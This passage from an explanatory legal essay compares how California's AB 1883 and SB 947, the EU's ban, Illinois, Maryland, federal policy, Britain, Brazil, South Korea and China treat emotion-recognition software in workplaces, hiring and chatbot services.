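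Newsom signed a companion law, SB 947, on the same day. From 1 July 2027, employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss anyone, and if they rely mainly on one, a person must check the decision against other evidence (GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026)). The employee must get written notice and can ask for a description of the data used. This is close to what the business coalition had suggested for surveillance tools. The final text doesn't ban emotion prediction, although California Employment Law Report described the bill as doing so. An earlier draft defined "predictive behavior analysis" to include inferring emotional states, according to the Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement. A union can waive SB 947 in a collective agreement that meets certain conditions, but AB 1883 has no such clause.

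### Four tools under both laws

The table compares the EU's workplace ban, as the Commission interprets it, with AB 1883.

| Tool | European Union | California, from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| A camera that scores call-centre staff for frustration | Illegal, with a possible exception for training | Illegal |
| A lorry camera that detects drowsiness | Legal under the ban, because fatigue is a physical state | Almost certainly legal |
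| A video-interview tool that scores applicants' enthusiasm | Illegal | Uncertain, because the law refers to employees |
| Software that infers mood from staff chat | Outside the ban, because text isn't biometric data | Illegal |

The Californian law has no equivalent of the Commission's allowance for training call-centre agents, so keeping the frustration scores away from the personnel department wouldn't make them legal. Its treatment of customers is less clear. The employer has to use the tool "on employees", but the emotional state only has to be "an individual's". Read literally, this wording might cover software that records both sides of a call and scores the customer's anger. Legislators probably didn't intend this, since the rest of the law is about protecting employees.

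In California, an employer using the lorry camera could argue that drowsiness probably isn't an emotional state and that the camera is there for safety. If the supplier added a label for anger, the employer would have only the safety defence, and the result would depend on the disputed safety clause. In the EU, the employer could try the ban's safety exception, but would have to show why it needed to detect anger as well as sleepiness or bad driving.

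Covering text makes the Californian law better suited to general-purpose AI, which can assess a message as easily as a photograph. The law also applies to some fairly harmless software. If a company uses AI to label each named employee's comments in a staff survey "frustrated" or "content", it may be breaking the law even though employees chose what to write, because the survey system collects employee data and the labels are inferences about individuals' emotions. Sorting anonymous comments by subject, such as pay or shift patterns, would be safer.

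Burger King's headset assistant, which HR Dive mentions in its coverage of the bill, is another borderline case. Counting polite words wouldn't break the law, but rating cashiers as friendly or irritable from their tone might. Canon's smile-activated door would probably also be legal in California.

### Job applicants in California

AB 1883 defines an employee as "a person employed by an employer", which doesn't naturally include job applicants. The Commission reads the EU ban as covering recruitment, but a Californian court would find it harder to read AB 1883 that way. An existing employee who applies for a promotion has a better claim to protection, so the same interview software might be illegal for internal candidates and legal for external ones. There is no good reason for this difference, since external applicants have even less power than staff.

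Other Californian rules give applicants some protection. Regulations in force since 1 October 2025 explain how discrimination law applies to automated hiring decisions (California Civil Rights Council's *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination*, 2025). They give software that analyses applicants' facial expressions or tone of voice as an example of something that may discriminate (Foley & Lardner's *California Leads the Way with New Regulations Addressing Use of AI*). An applicant with facial paralysis could use these rules to challenge a low enthusiasm score, but the rules wouldn't help someone who objected only to having their enthusiasm judged by software.

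Businesses subject to the state's main privacy law must also assess the risks before they use software to infer applicants' or employees' ability, performance or reliability from systematic observation. They have until 31 December 2027 to assess systems that were in use before 2026 and are still running (Inside Privacy's *Navigating California's New and Emerging AI Employment Regulations*). Companies that use personal information to train emotion recognition must also do an assessment, according to JD Supra's *New CCPA Risk Assessment and Automated Decision-making Technology Regulations*. The assessment requirement may discourage careless employers, but it does not give applicants a right to refuse.

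### Illinois, Maryland and federal law

Illinois and Maryland rely mainly on consent. The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires private companies to give written notice and get a written release before collecting a scan of someone's face geometry. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. A 2024 amendment stopped them from claiming again each time a company repeats the same scan. Because of the threat of lawsuits, ignoring this law may cost companies more than ignoring AB 1883.

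But the Illinois law lets an employer make the release a condition of employment, so an employee who refuses to sign can lose the job. That would fail the GDPR's test of freely given consent. It is also doubtful that the Illinois law covers emotion software that can't identify anyone. In a 2024 case against Meta, a federal appeals court held that the law covers face data only if it can identify a person.

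Since 2020, Illinois has also had a law specifically on AI analysis of video interviews. An employer must tell applicants about the analysis beforehand, explain how it works and what characteristics it assesses, and get their consent. Applicants can have the video deleted within 30 days of asking. The law doesn't require the employer to offer another kind of interview to someone who refuses, so applicants may have to consent to be considered for the job. Since January 2026, Illinois has also forbidden employers to use AI in ways that discriminate against applicants or staff.

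Maryland's 2020 law forbids employers from using a facial recognition service to create a template of an applicant's face during an interview unless the applicant signs a waiver. The law defines such a service as technology for recognising or persistently tracking people, so a tool that only scored expressions might fall outside the law.

Congress has passed no general ban on emotion recognition at work. The Stop Spying Bosses Act, introduced in 2023, would have made employers disclose their surveillance and limited how they could use it, but the bill did not pass. Federal politicians have put more effort into stopping states from regulating AI. A 2025 budget bill included a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. That December, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge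 such laws in court.

An executive order can't repeal a California statute, so the federal government would have to persuade a court that AB 1883 conflicts with federal law or the Constitution, or persuade Congress to override it. States have long regulated working conditions, which should help California defend the law. Newsom was still complaining about the lack of comprehensive federal rules when he signed it, ABC News reported.

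### Britain, Brazil and South Korea

In October 2022, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, warned organisations about emotion analysis, saying it had yet to see such technology meet data protection requirements and was worried about discrimination. The regulator's February 2024 biometric guidance covered recognising people but not classifying their emotions. In a June 2025 strategy, it promised to set a high bar for using AI to infer emotions or intentions from people's bodies or behaviour. The UK has no specific ban like the EU's, but British employers still have to justify such systems under general data protection law.

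Since the São Paulo metro ruling, Brazil's legislators have begun writing more specific rules. In December 2024 the Senate approved a general AI bill and sent it to the lower house. The bill would classify some biometric emotion recognition as high-risk instead of banning it. A 2025 law on protecting children online goes further, forbidding companies to use emotional analysis to target advertising at children and teenagers. The law addresses the fear of manipulation directly, and regulators don't have to prove significant harm, as they would under the EU's bans on manipulation. It could therefore apply to an app that used a child's sadness to choose an advertisement for a cheap toy.

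South Korea's AI Basic Act, which has applied since January 2026, does not ban emotion recognition at work. It does treat AI that significantly affects people's rights, including in hiring, as "high-impact". Providers of such systems must manage risks, arrange human oversight and tell people in advance that they are dealing with AI. These rules would probably cover an interview tool that scored enthusiasm.

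### When the law requires emotion detection

China's Personal Information Protection Law treats biometric data as sensitive, and organisations that rely on consent to process it must obtain that consent separately. Employers can also rely on other grounds, including necessity for managing staff under lawful workplace rules. That could give them more freedom than European employers have, but they would still have to show that they needed to know their staff's moods.

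In December 2025, China's internet regulator proposed requiring providers of chatbots and other services that imitate human personalities to assess users' emotions, rather than banning them from doing so. Providers would also have to assess how dependent users are on the service, and intervene if they detect extreme emotions or addiction. If a user talked about suicide, a person would have to take over the conversation. The draft rules would also forbid providers to use emotional traps to push users into unreasonable decisions.

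The case for such a duty is strong when someone is in danger. The provider of a companion app that encourages people to confide in it shouldn't ignore a suicidal message, and it can detect one without a camera.

A general duty to assess users' emotions is harder to defend. The provider would have to monitor millions of people who are in no danger, and users might have no way to refuse. The provider would also learn who is lonely or dependent, and could use that information to keep them paying. A rule could reduce this risk by limiting detection to signs of serious danger, forbidding commercial use of the results, and requiring the provider to delete them once they are no longer needed to help the user.
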